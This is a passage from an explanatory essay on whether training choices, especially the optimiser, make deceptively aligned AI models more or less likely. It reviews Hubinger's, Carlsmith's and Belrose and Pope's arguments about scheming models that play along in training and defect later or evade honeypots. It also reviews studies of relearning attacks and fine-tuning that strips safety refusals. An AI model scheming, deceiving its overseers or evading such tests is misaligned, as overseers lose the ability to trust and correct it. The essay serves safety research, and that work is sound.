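| Corrigibly aligned | To find out what the developers want and do it | Its goal points to the right place | Martin Luther, who studies the Bible in order to obey it |
| Deceptively aligned | Something else, over the long term | Playing along serves its own goal | Blaise Pascal, who obeys to stay out of hell |

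*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and several colleagues, introduced deceptive alignment. It describes models that search internally for actions that score well on an objective of their own. The 2022 talk adds an estimate of which kind of model would result from training, under two different assumptions about inductive bias.

### High and low path dependence

The two assumptions concern path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Under high path dependence, the circuits (working parts) that a network learns early persist to the end of training and vary from run to run, so predicting the final model requires following the order in which it learns things. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge to essentially the same solution, and later circuits often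 replace earlier ones, so a fixed criterion such as simplicity is enough to predict the result.

These definitions combine two kinds of predictability, whether the finished model can be predicted from a half-trained one and whether the result of one run can be predicted from another with slightly different settings. The post assumes that a process with more of the first has less of the second, but leaves open whether that is true. Hubinger accepts that a process could have both, and uses the two extremes to simplify the analysis. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence. How much real runs vary has to be measured, and a reply to the post argues that the amount probably differs between training processes, so developers might be able to choose it.

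Developers have reasons to want either high or low path dependence. If it is high, the result of a check for dangerous goals halfway through training probably still holds at the end, and a small early correction can have a lasting effect. But two companies that follow nearly the same recipe may get models with different goals. If path dependence is low, the recipe is more reliable, and developers could perhaps build a chosen bias into training in nearly pure form. An early check would then be of little use, since late changes can wipe out the circuits it examined.

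### If the order of learning decides

For high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes to each kind of model by their length and by how much each step improves performance. All three routes start from a model with rough proxies for the developers' objective, such as "go right", and a partial model of the world. Training improves both. At some point the model also acquires situational awareness, meaning it knows it is in training and understands how training works.

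For internal alignment, the proxies must become perfect before the model becomes situationally aware. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely when the objective is complex, because improving a proxy has diminishing returns. If a proxy fails in one episode (one attempt at the task) out of ten, halving its failures raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. If it fails in one out of a thousand, halving them adds only 0.05 points. Learning about the world also has diminishing returns, but it accounts for most of the early gains on hard tasks. Training should therefore improve both together, and the model should become situationally aware while its proxies are still imperfect.

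By then, the model knows more about what the developers want than its proxies reflect. Connecting its behaviour to that knowledge would raise its score. One way to do this is to replace the proxies with a pointer to the relevant part of the world model, which produces a corrigibly aligned model. But the pointer has to be exactly right. "What the person in that chair says" and "what the head of the company says" may agree in nearly every training example. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. If that is a human, learning more about mothers won't help, because the duckling's goal is still to follow the first thing it saw. Gradient descent has to correct each such error separately, again with diminishing returns.

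Alternatively, training could keep the proxies and extend them in time. A model that pursues gold coins in the current episode would come to pursue them forever. If it understands training, it can work out that performing well now protects its chance of collecting coins later. It then uses everything it knows about the developers' wishes to perform well, so training doesn't need to refine a pointer to those wishes. Hubinger thinks this is the shortest route to a high score. The result is also stable, because the model scores equally well whether it cares about coins, stamps or paperclips, and so only regularisation, such as weight decay, pushes its goal in any direction.

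The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines these steps in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He doubts that gradient descent could extend a model's concern from "this episode" to "for ever", because it makes small adjustments and each one has to improve the score. If a model's concern extends only a few minutes beyond the episode, it has no reason to behave as training rewards unless something it cares about in those minutes depends on its behaviour now. Without that reason, its score doesn't rise, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but doesn't think it rules the change out, because a network with very many weights may offer some gradual path.

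His other objection is that the intended goal may be as close to the model's current goal as a long-term one is. If a model trained to collect gold coins has learned to collect round gold things, narrowing its goal to coins seems about as easy as extending "round gold things" over all time. Training has also been pushing the model towards the intended goal from the start. But a great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has.

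A long-term goal could also arise for reasons other than its effect on the score. This avoids the problem of small steps, but it assumes that ordinary training would produce a goal that reaches beyond the episode, which Carlsmith considers one of the weaker parts of the usual story. Before a model becomes situationally aware, it has no reason to hide its goals, and developers can reward modest behaviour and penalise attempts to gain power. But Carlsmith notes that developers may not think of every dangerous proxy, and that a model that has learned to predict large amounts of text may already be close to situational awareness when such training begins.

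Hubinger makes an exception for pretraining. He guessed that pretraining alone would not produce deception, because "predict the next word" is a simple objective that a model might learn accurately before it understands its situation. Fine-tuning for human approval gives the model a more complicated objective and makes deception harder to avoid.

None of this distinguishes between SGD, Adam and Muon. But if the order of learning is decisive, the update rule might matter a great deal. An idealised Muon learns strong and weak patterns together, whereas gradient descent from small weights learns the strong ones first. An optimiser that learns weak patterns faster could help a model refine its proxies sooner, because the proxies' remaining errors are rare. It could also help the model learn rare facts about training sooner, and we can't tell from Hubinger's argument which effect would be larger.

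### If the simplest solution wins

Under low path dependence, the path that training takes no longer matters, and Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. He counts a model as simpler if the algorithm in its weights takes less code to write down, and as faster if that algorithm takes less computation to run.

He imagines each model as a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. If K stands for the length of the code, then

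K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(procedure) + K(goal)

All three kinds of model need to understand the world and plan well, so he takes the first two terms to be equal. An internally aligned model has to contain a complete statement of the developers' objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer that correctly identifies that objective in every case. A deceptively aligned model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal. As developers train for more complicated objectives, K(goal) grows for both aligned models and stays the same for the deceptive one, so deception eventually becomes the simplest solution.

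Hubinger argues that a deceptive model can represent the developers' objective in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes for each input, instead of storing it in its weights. The model needs some representation of that objective to imitate an aligned model, but it can use its world model to work out what the developers want each time it runs. In his view, this requires more computation but not a longer description in the weights.

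A deceptive model needs more computation than an aligned one because it must first work out that appearing aligned serves its own goal, while an aligned model can act on its goal directly. A preference for speed would therefore favour aligned models. Hubinger finds only a little hope in this, because developers build larger models so that they can use more computation.

He supports the point with an experiment on translation models of different sizes. Test performance was worst at about the size where a model could first fit its training data perfectly, and larger models did better. He takes the smallest model that fits the data as a stand-in for the fastest, and concludes that a strong speed bias would ruin generalisation. The stand-in is questionable because the number of weights limits how much a network can store as well as how much it can compute. The same experiment could therefore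 count against a bias towards solutions that use few weights, which is one meaning of "simple".

A milder version would reward low average computation instead of capping the maximum. Hubinger suggests that asking a model to reason in writing, as briefly as each problem allows, might do this. The model could answer easy inputs without deceptive reasoning, though deception might still be the easiest way to answer hard ones.

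Hubinger expresses deception's advantage in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, but he doesn't claim to know how large the advantage is. Ten bits would make deception about a thousand times as likely as the alternative, and he thinks modest changes to training might overcome that. Ten thousand bits might require developers to rebuild the entire training process.

### How much simplicity is worth

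How much a simpler goal helps depends on why training would favour simplicity. Carlsmith distinguishes two possible reasons. Simplicity may contribute to reward, the score that training raises, because a model that stores its goal in fewer weights can use the spare ones to perform better. Or simplicity may be an extra criterion, so that training favours the simpler of two models even when they score the same.

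If simplicity matters only because it contributes to reward, it is enough to ask which model would score highest, and simplicity that doesn't improve performance can be ignored. If simplicity is an extra criterion, which model training produces also depends on what else training selects for and how strongly. Those biases are poorly understood, but developers might be able to change them. Hubinger told Carlsmith that the two descriptions are equivalent once the constants are right, but Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the choice between them irrelevant. He argues that if a house-buyer looks very hard for the lowest price and also has some tastes nobody understands, price is the better guide to what they will buy.

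Carlsmith also tries to estimate the saving. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so a deceptive model that left honesty out of its goal would save at most a millionth of its capacity.

Even this is too generous, because every model in the comparison already represents the concept in its world model. The models differ only in which concept they point to. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one weight per bit, a deceptive model with the shortest possible pointer uses about 50 fewer weights, out of a trillion, than a model with a pointer of average length.

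Saving fifty weights adds a negligible amount to reward, but it could have an enormous effect if simplicity is an extra criterion. If each additional bit of code halves a model's probability, as in theories of ideal induction, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Whether the saving matters therefore depends almost entirely on which of Carlsmith's two reasons is correct.

A small difference in performance could still cancel the deceptive model's simplicity advantage. Under the Bayesian rule behind the free energy, a factor of 2⁵⁰, or e^34.7, corresponds to a difference of 34.7 in total loss. With a billion examples, the deceptive model would lose this advantage if its loss were higher by 0.000000035 per example. The extra reasoning needed for deception might easily raise the loss by that much if it used capacity the model needed for the task. The simplicity argument therefore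 works only if the two models score almost exactly the same, or if deception has a far larger advantage in bits. Real training isn't exact Bayesian inference, so these numbers only show how sensitive the conclusion is.

Carlsmith also questions Hubinger's decomposition. A deceptive model has to judge when to play along and when to act on its own goal, and the machinery for this may take up weights as well as computing time. If so, the procedures are not equally complex, and the extra complexity could easily cancel out a saving of 50 bits in the goal.

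Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly prefers simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a deceptive model should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins might want to maximise hydrogen. He is sceptical of this prediction, and most accounts of deception instead assume a goal with some connection to training. But if concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, the developers' objective should be easier to turn into a goal too.

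Theory links gradient descent to low-rank matrices and flat solutions, but these don't necessarily have short descriptions as programs, which is the kind of simplicity Hubinger has in mind. Carlsmith prefers to judge simplicity by the number of weights a network uses for an algorithm, which is closer to something one could measure. He also warns against calling a model "simple" just because it is likely, since the simplicity argument would then be circular.

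### Counting the ways to fit

A related argument relies on counting rather than simplicity. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Here the Xs are models that scheme and the Ys are aligned models. An aligned model needs a specific goal, while almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so there are "more" schemers than aligned models with a high score.

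What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument is the direct inference from this that training probably selects a schemer. He doesn't rely on it. It depends on all high-scoring models being equally likely, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might lead training to favour one over the other. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is weak evidence of where he ate.

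Even a huge ratio of scheming goals to other goals can be misleading. Suppose the ratio were 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each step of gradient descent could at least halve the number of goals still possible. A hundred extra steps would offset the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith invented the ratio, and the example shows only that the available selection pressure could be large enough, not that it would act against scheming.

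He gives most weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves serious consideration unless someone can give a good explanation of why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

### The overfitting objection

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), first published on the AI Optimists blog. They point out that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they memorise the training data and fail on everything else. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to give the right answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give almost any answers.

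Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set perfectly is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Hardly any of these would get even half of the remaining problems right, yet trained networks do generalise. They are also capable of overfitting. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out data and obtained models with near-perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy. In one comparison, SGD found a solution with 98.5% test accuracy, although many nearby solutions had less than 53%. Something in training strongly favours some perfect fits over others, so it is unsafe to treat them as equally likely.

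Hubinger and others object, in replies beneath the essay, that it counts the wrong things. Belrose and Pope count functions, whereas Hubinger wants to count the programs or sets of weights that produce them. A great many of these can produce the same simple function, because the parts that the function doesn't need can take any value.

A toy calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose a network's weights are a program of 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition takes 200 bits, and the other 800 can be anything without affecting the output, so 2⁸⁰⁰ programs implement the rule. Memorising the training examples takes 700 bits, and the other 300 determine the answers on other inputs. These 2³⁰⁰ memorising programs may compute 2³⁰⁰ different functions, whereas the rule is a single function. But a random program that fits the data is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to implement the rule as to memorise,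 so if we count programs rather than functions, networks should generalise.

Steven Byrnes, in the same discussion, argues that the counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. "The goal is", with the goal left unspecified, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if random bits fill in the rest, the result is almost certainly an unintended goal. A network that gave random answers to addition problems wouldn't fit its training data, but a capable schemer with a random goal can fit it, because any goal gives it a reason to answer correctly for now.

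This repairs the logic but leaves the conclusion open. Suppose an aligned goal takes 100 bits, while a deceptive model takes 40 bits to pursue whatever random goal it has. Deception is then favoured by a factor of 2⁶⁰. If deciding when to play along takes another 80 bits, alignment is favoured by a factor of 2²⁰ instead. Neither side has estimated these quantities for a real network. The local learning coefficient is closer to the right kind of count because it measures volume in weight space. But a comparison would require measuring it for an aligned and a deceptive model that behave the same way in training.

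Byrnes adds that the debate already assumes a model capable of deception. Planning and deceiving are complicated, so networks that can do both would be rare in a count over all networks, but a very capable model already has most of that complexity. Scheming may still need mechanisms beyond those required for general capability.

The evidence on overfitting is also of limited relevance to deception. An overfitted network fails on held-out examples, so developers can see the problem, but a deceptive model would pass the same test. Good test accuracy therefore shows that training doesn't produce functions at random, but not which motive a model that passes every test will have. Another participant in the discussion cites a more relevant result from the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of training episodes made the agent seek the coin,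 although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the data. Byrnes replies that such agents were far too simple to scheme.

Belrose and Pope also argue against the idea that a model stores its goal in a separate slot. They see goals as only a way of summarising behaviour, and think training produces a collection of habits that different situations trigger. They add that keeping a general planner separate from its goal is inefficient, because a network can do a particular task better if it specialises. If they are right, counting the goals that could fill the slot is meaningless. But even a collection of habits could include long-term planning that works against the developers, so their argument weakens Hubinger's calculation but does not rule out the behaviour he fears.

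Belrose and Pope argue briefly that inductive bias opposes scheming. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that networks favour functions whose outputs change slowly with the input. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it had escaped supervision. However, language models already change their answers sharply when a question gains the word "not", so a general preference for smooth functions doesn't prevent large changes where training rewards them. It is less clear whether training would produce the schemer's change in behaviour without rewarding it. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems far too confident given how little either side can measure.

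The overfitting objection defeats the strict argument, because a large number of possible schemers is not, by itself, evidence that training will produce one. Carlsmith's hazy version is still a reason to investigate, but it can't support a particular probability.

### What observed deception can show

Incentives alone can often explain deceptive behaviour in current models, so such behaviour often doesn't show whether the optimiser's preferences decide if a model becomes deceptive. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a "behavioural selection model" in 2025 to predict which motives training would produce. In a follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen asks which "cognitive patterns", the internal processes that drive a model's actions, would do most during training to bring about their own selection.

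He gives three candidates. Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or aim for something close to selection, such as reward. Schemers seek selection as a means to long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results directly into a program. In the ideal case, all three behave identically in training, because each does whatever training selects most strongly.

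Selection can't separate them in that case, so any difference has to come from elsewhere. In terms of probabilities,

odds after training = odds before selection × relative success in training

If inductive bias and earlier training make a kludge ten times as likely as a schemer, and the two score the same, the kludge is still ten times as likely at the end of training. This is Hubinger's original problem. If one of them scores slightly better over many updates, selection can outweigh the initial odds, which is why the extra reasoning schemers need could matter so much.

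Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, is common in current systems. Mallen complains that people often fail to separate the behaviour from its possible motives. All three candidates would hack rewards if training rewarded it, so the behaviour is evidence about incentives but little evidence about which candidate training favours. The candidates would differ in new situations, where a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to obtain reward and a schemer would look for lasting power. A kludge tuned to its training tasks would be unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

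Deception that developers neither trained for nor rewarded would therefore be more informative. Hubinger recommends looking for it with honeypots, which are tests where a model appears to have a chance to act against its developers without being caught. He expects honeypots to expose some early deceptive models but to fail once models can recognise them. Training against the deception they expose could make a model honest or make it more careful about when to defect. Hubinger expects the latter, because it is a smaller change. After such training, it is hard to tell whether a model that passes the next honeypot is honest or just more careful.

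Even finding a model that clearly schemes would not show that the optimiser was responsible. Its training text might have contained descriptions of scheming, or its tasks might have rewarded long-term plans. To isolate the optimiser's effect, researchers would have to change the optimiser while keeping the data, architecture and rewards fixed, then compare how the models behave in situations where different motives would lead to different actions.

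Motives may also change after training. Mallen expects models with better memory and more contact with each other to revise their aims through reflection and something like cultural evolution. He thinks reflection might be the main source of AI motivations. Inductive bias would then influence where that process starts, and a model that left training with harmless motives could acquire dangerous ones later.

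## The view that the optimiser can be chosen to make models safer

Every training process has some inductive bias, so developers could try to choose it. Pascanu and colleagues argue for this in general, without discussing safety. They want researchers to decide what kind of solution they want and design optimisers to reach it, even if training is slower.

They distinguish between what a network can represent and what it can learn. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But the gradient can shrink to almost nothing on the way to some of those computations, which leaves gradient descent with no signal to follow. The optimiser therefore helps determine which models a developer can get from a given architecture.

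### Less forgetting with Shampoo

Their main example is Shampoo, an optimiser that works on whole matrices, as Muon does. For a gradient matrix G it keeps a running total L of GGᵀ and a running total R of GᵀG, and its step is

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

If the totals contain only the current gradient, the step reduces to −η U Vᵀ, which is Muon's update without momentum.

Pascanu and colleagues expect methods that account for interactions between weights to waste less movement. For example, if the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights start at zero, moving either weight alone by 2 removes the error, but moving both by 2 makes their sum 4 and leaves an error of the same size with the opposite sign. A method that accounts for the interaction moves each weight by 1. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian describe this interaction, and Adam has no counterpart to them because it rescales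 each weight's update separately. Pascanu and colleagues think repeated overshooting and correction spread what a network learns over more directions than it needs, so later training disturbs more of it.

They tested this on handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged. A network with one hidden layer learned three different rearrangements in sequence. For each of ten random seeds, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights, and each optimiser's settings were tuned separately. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average test performance across all three. Training on each task had stopped when test error was lowest, so they attribute the advantage to less forgetting. In the network with 100 hidden units, Shampoo's representation also had a lower effective rank.

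In theory, when a linear network learns a single task, gradient descent from small weights goes through low-rank stages and an idealised Muon, a close relative of Shampoo, does not. That would suggest the opposite of this result. The two don't conflict, because the theory covers only that setting, but the rank of a trained network's representation is hard to predict from the update rule.

In another experiment, a network trained on images of the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, for one epoch each. With Adam, it ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept only some accuracy on earlier pairs, but more than with Adam. Adam also produced more similar features for different digits than Shampoo did. Pascanu and colleagues didn't vary the representation separately from the optimiser in either experiment, so the difference in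 representation may accompany the reduced forgetting without causing it.

### An update rule that favours sparse solutions

Their second example starts from an existing method, Power-propagation, which replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where φ is the number that training adjusts and α is greater than 1. The gradient for φ then contains a factor of |φ|^(α−1), so a weight near zero hardly moves. Pascanu and colleagues point out that one can leave the network alone and put the factor into the optimiser:

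θ ← θ − η |θ|^β g

For small steps the two versions agree if β = 2 − 2/α.

The earlier model with two weights and a single example, input (2, 1) with target 5, shows the effect. With β = 1, a small learning rate and both weights starting at 0.01, training ends near (2.42, 0.16). The prediction for (1, −1) is then about 2.27, compared with 1 under gradient descent. Each weight grows in proportion to its own size, and the first grows at twice the rate of the second because its gradient is twice as large. The first weight therefore fits the example almost alone, before the second has moved far from zero. With smaller starting weights, the result approaches (2.5, 0), and a developer could delete the second weight with almost no effect.

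This rule makes training slower, and β needs careful tuning. Power-propagation also loses much of its effect under ordinary Adam, since dividing by √v largely cancels the extra factor. Pascanu and colleagues argue that a penalty added to the loss could not reproduce the effect exactly. But in the two-weight model, a small penalty on |w₁| + |w₂| would also lead to (2.5, 0) or very close to it, so any real difference would have to appear in networks with more complicated losses.

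### Two objections and the replies

Power-propagation suggests an objection. If rewriting the network has the same effect as changing the optimiser, researchers could fix the optimiser and have one fewer thing to search over. Pascanu and colleagues don't dispute the equivalence, but they reply that some biases may be easier to express in the update rule, and that people who fine-tune a large pretrained model usually can't change its architecture but can change how they train it. Most safety training is fine-tuning of this kind.

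They also consider the objection that engineers shouldn't build in biases by hand, because systems should learn what they need from data. They answer that every standard recipe already contains biases, chosen or not, so it is better to understand and use them. That seems right, but it leaves open which bias to build. A designer has to express the desired property in terms of weights, gradients or losses, and nobody knows how to do that for honesty, although it is easy for sparsity.

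### The same idea applied to safety

AISI asks which choices of optimiser or architecture most strongly bias a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. It hopes for a theory that developers could use to predict, for instance, which learning-rate schedule would lead to harmful behaviour, so that they could intervene before training ends. It proposes a "phase diagram" that maps training conditions, such as the size of the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data, to the kind of model they produce. The local learning coefficient is one candidate for distinguishing these kinds of model. AISI also asks whether a brief intervention at a critical moment would be enough or whether developers would have to steer training continuously.

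Researchers who apply singular learning theory to alignment hope to go further. They want to infer a model's internal algorithms from the geometry of the loss around its weights, and eventually to control which algorithms it learns by controlling that geometry. They hypothesise that patterns in the training data shape the loss, which shapes the stages of learning, which in turn determine the algorithms the model ends up with. If they could work backwards through these steps, they could find out how to change training so that the learned algorithm meets a given requirement. They mainly have in mind changes to the data, but they still have to account for the optimiser because their theory is mostly Bayesian.

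Neither programme has yet identified an optimiser that makes deception less likely. Researchers have made more progress on narrower goals, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model and preserving its refusals when someone trains it further.

### Making unlearning last

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. The removal is often shallow. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the model on a few examples of the removed material, and much of the rest comes back. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of sharpness, in which a small change to the weights can undo the unlearning. On this view, training should look for weights where the unlearning survives small changes.

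The method uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Here that loss is the "forget loss", which is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge. A separate loss protects the model's other abilities.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, give an approximation for the worst loss within distance ρ:

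L + ρ‖∇L‖ + (ρ²/2) λ_max

where λ_max is the sharpness. The second term, like the implicit penalty from gradient descent's finite steps, vanishes at a minimum. The third term doesn't, so the worst-case loss distinguishes flat minima from sharp ones.

Fan and colleagues removed hazardous biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Their main baseline was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted material as answers to avoid. They measured effectiveness as one minus the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, so guessing randomly among four options would score 0.75. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

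| Method | Before attack | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

SAM helps most against the lighter attacks. Sixty examples still undo most of the unlearning, and an attacker who has the weights can use as many as they can find. SAM also improved two other unlearning methods, and it preserved NPO's unlearning under adversarial prompts, which don't change the weights. SAM gave little protection when ρ was 0.001, and it interfered with the unlearning when ρ was 0.1. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process images as well as text.

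SAM changes the loss that training minimises, so these results don't show what the optimiser alone can do. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Downgrade to Upgrade* by keeping the unlearning objective fixed and changing the optimiser. They compare Sophia, which uses curvature, with Adam, with versions of Adam that round each update to eight bits or one bit, and with a zeroth-order method, which computes no gradients. This last method measures the loss at two nearby points on opposite sides of the current weights, then moves the weights towards the point with the lower loss, in proportion to the difference. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the loss averaged over a small neighbourhood, which connects the method with flatness.

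The models had to forget text from the Harry Potter books or from BBC news. Sophia and the three versions of Adam gave similar results at first when used with NPO. Lang and colleagues then compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. More of the forgotten text came back with Sophia than with Adam, and less came back with one-bit Adam. The one-bit methods only occasionally helped models resist 100 steps of relearning. Unlearning with the zeroth-order method lasted best, but it was less thorough to begin with and did more damage to other knowledge. A damaged model may relearn more slowly, which would explain part of this apparent durability.

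Two further results make it less likely that this explanation is complete. Models halfway between the Adam solution and the one-bit solutions performed much like both, which suggests that these optimisers found the same region of low loss. Models between the Adam and zeroth-order solutions did not, so the zeroth-order method seems to have reached a different region. Lang and colleagues also built a hybrid that alternates 20 steps of Adam with 20 zeroth-order steps. It preserved the other knowledge and withstood both compression and relearning better than SAM on the Harry Potter books. This is fairly good evidence that the optimiser can affect how long unlearning lasts.

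Their explanation for the one-bit methods is less convincing. They say rounding maps slightly disturbed weights to the same values, but these methods round the updates, not the weights.

### Flatness in safety training

Yang and colleagues apply SAM to preference training, which teaches a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to find a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers. SAM then perturbs only the 1% of neurons closest to that direction. In their tests, fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss.

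The ShaPO paper compares its method with seven baselines on four models and reports large gains. On four sets of harmful prompts unlike the training data, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate (the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer) was 0.70% with ShaPO and 22.85% with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard preference-training method.

Most of that difference does not come from flatness. When Yang and colleagues kept DPO's loss and added only the selective perturbation, attack success fell from 28.78% to 26.31% according to one automated judge. Perturbing every neuron gave 26.83%, and perturbing random ones gave 28.56%. On prompts like those in training, the selective version did slightly worse than plain DPO according to the same judge.

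Changing the loss to Dr.DPO, a variant designed for unreliable preference labels, reduced attack success on the unfamiliar prompts to 3.72% without SAM. Adding an extra reward model reduced it to 2.25%, and then adding ShaPO's perturbation reduced it to 1.30%. The last step is a large proportional reduction, so flatness may be a useful supplement. Yang and colleagues also report that flatter models were safer, with a maximum curvature of 14.95 for DPO, 9.50 for Dr.DPO and 6.25 for a version of ShaPO. But Dr.DPO is flatter than DPO even though it doesn't control sharpness, so a better loss may explain both its flatness and its safety.

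### Losing safety in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its safety training. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes much of this to poor optimisation settings. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut the share of unsafe responses from Llama models from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness. The paper also proposes keeping an exponential moving average of the weights, which smooths changes in the weights during training and needs no extra safety data. The figures come from keyword matching, a crude test that can count an unusual refusal as compliance or an evasive answer as a refusal.

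In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a preference for flatness prevents the damage. They fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions in three ways: updating all the weights normally, updating them all with an adaptive form of SAM that scales its perturbations to the size of each weight, or using LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

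| Model and number of examples | Full fine-tuning | Adaptive SAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama, 5,000 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen, 100 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 5,000 | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |

With 100 examples, SAM helped Qwen considerably and Llama a little. With 5,000, it barely helped Llama and did not help Qwen. It still helped somewhat in versions of the models that had received 10,000 extra safety examples. After 5,000 examples, for instance, attacks on that version of Llama succeeded 49.4% of the time with SAM and 67.6% without it.

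The methods were not compared under the same training settings. LoRA's learning rate was four times that of the other methods. Full fine-tuning used batches of 20 and SAM batches of 10, so SAM took about 50 steps on 100 examples, compared with 25 for full fine-tuning. These settings affect safety, according to *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. Guo and colleagues also used only two random seeds. Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model unusually badly, too. Training on 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, and training on 5,000 lowered it to 28.0%, close to guessing. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples. LoRA's advantage may therefore come from changing the model less rather than from a bias towards safe solutions.

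Guo and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to the last layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a measure of curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusing and complying. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce attack success to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary ones. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) also conclude that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it, and they use curvature to restore it. For a developer who controls the model, such a repair may be more practical than a special optimiser.

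There is also a theoretical reason to expect flatness to give only temporary protection. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that, even if fine-tuning starts at right angles to every direction that matters for safety, the curvature of the new task's loss bends its path towards them. If the bend is constant, the distance moved in those directions grows with the square of training time t. Near a safe solution, the damage grows with the square of that distance, and so in proportion to t⁴. In this approximation, halving the sharpness halves the damage at any given time, but training for 19% longer brings the damage back to its old level. Guo and colleagues' attack rates are too close to their ceiling after 100 examples to test whether damage grows as t⁴.

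Other researchers restrict the updates directly. At each step, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) removes the part of the update that conflicts with a safety gradient, which it can estimate from a single example. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that conflict is only part of the problem. When they chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, attack success on Llama was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. *AsFT* keeps updates close to the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version, because moves at right angles to that line quickly damaged safety. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits how often safety gets worse, without changing the optimiser, since a good average can hide a few serious failures.

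### What the evidence leaves out

In their own experiments, Pascanu and colleagues use small networks that classify handwritten digits. They present these experiments as closer to thought experiments than to proof of a method. Less forgetting might help a language model keep its safety training, but they did not test that or measure any other safety outcome.

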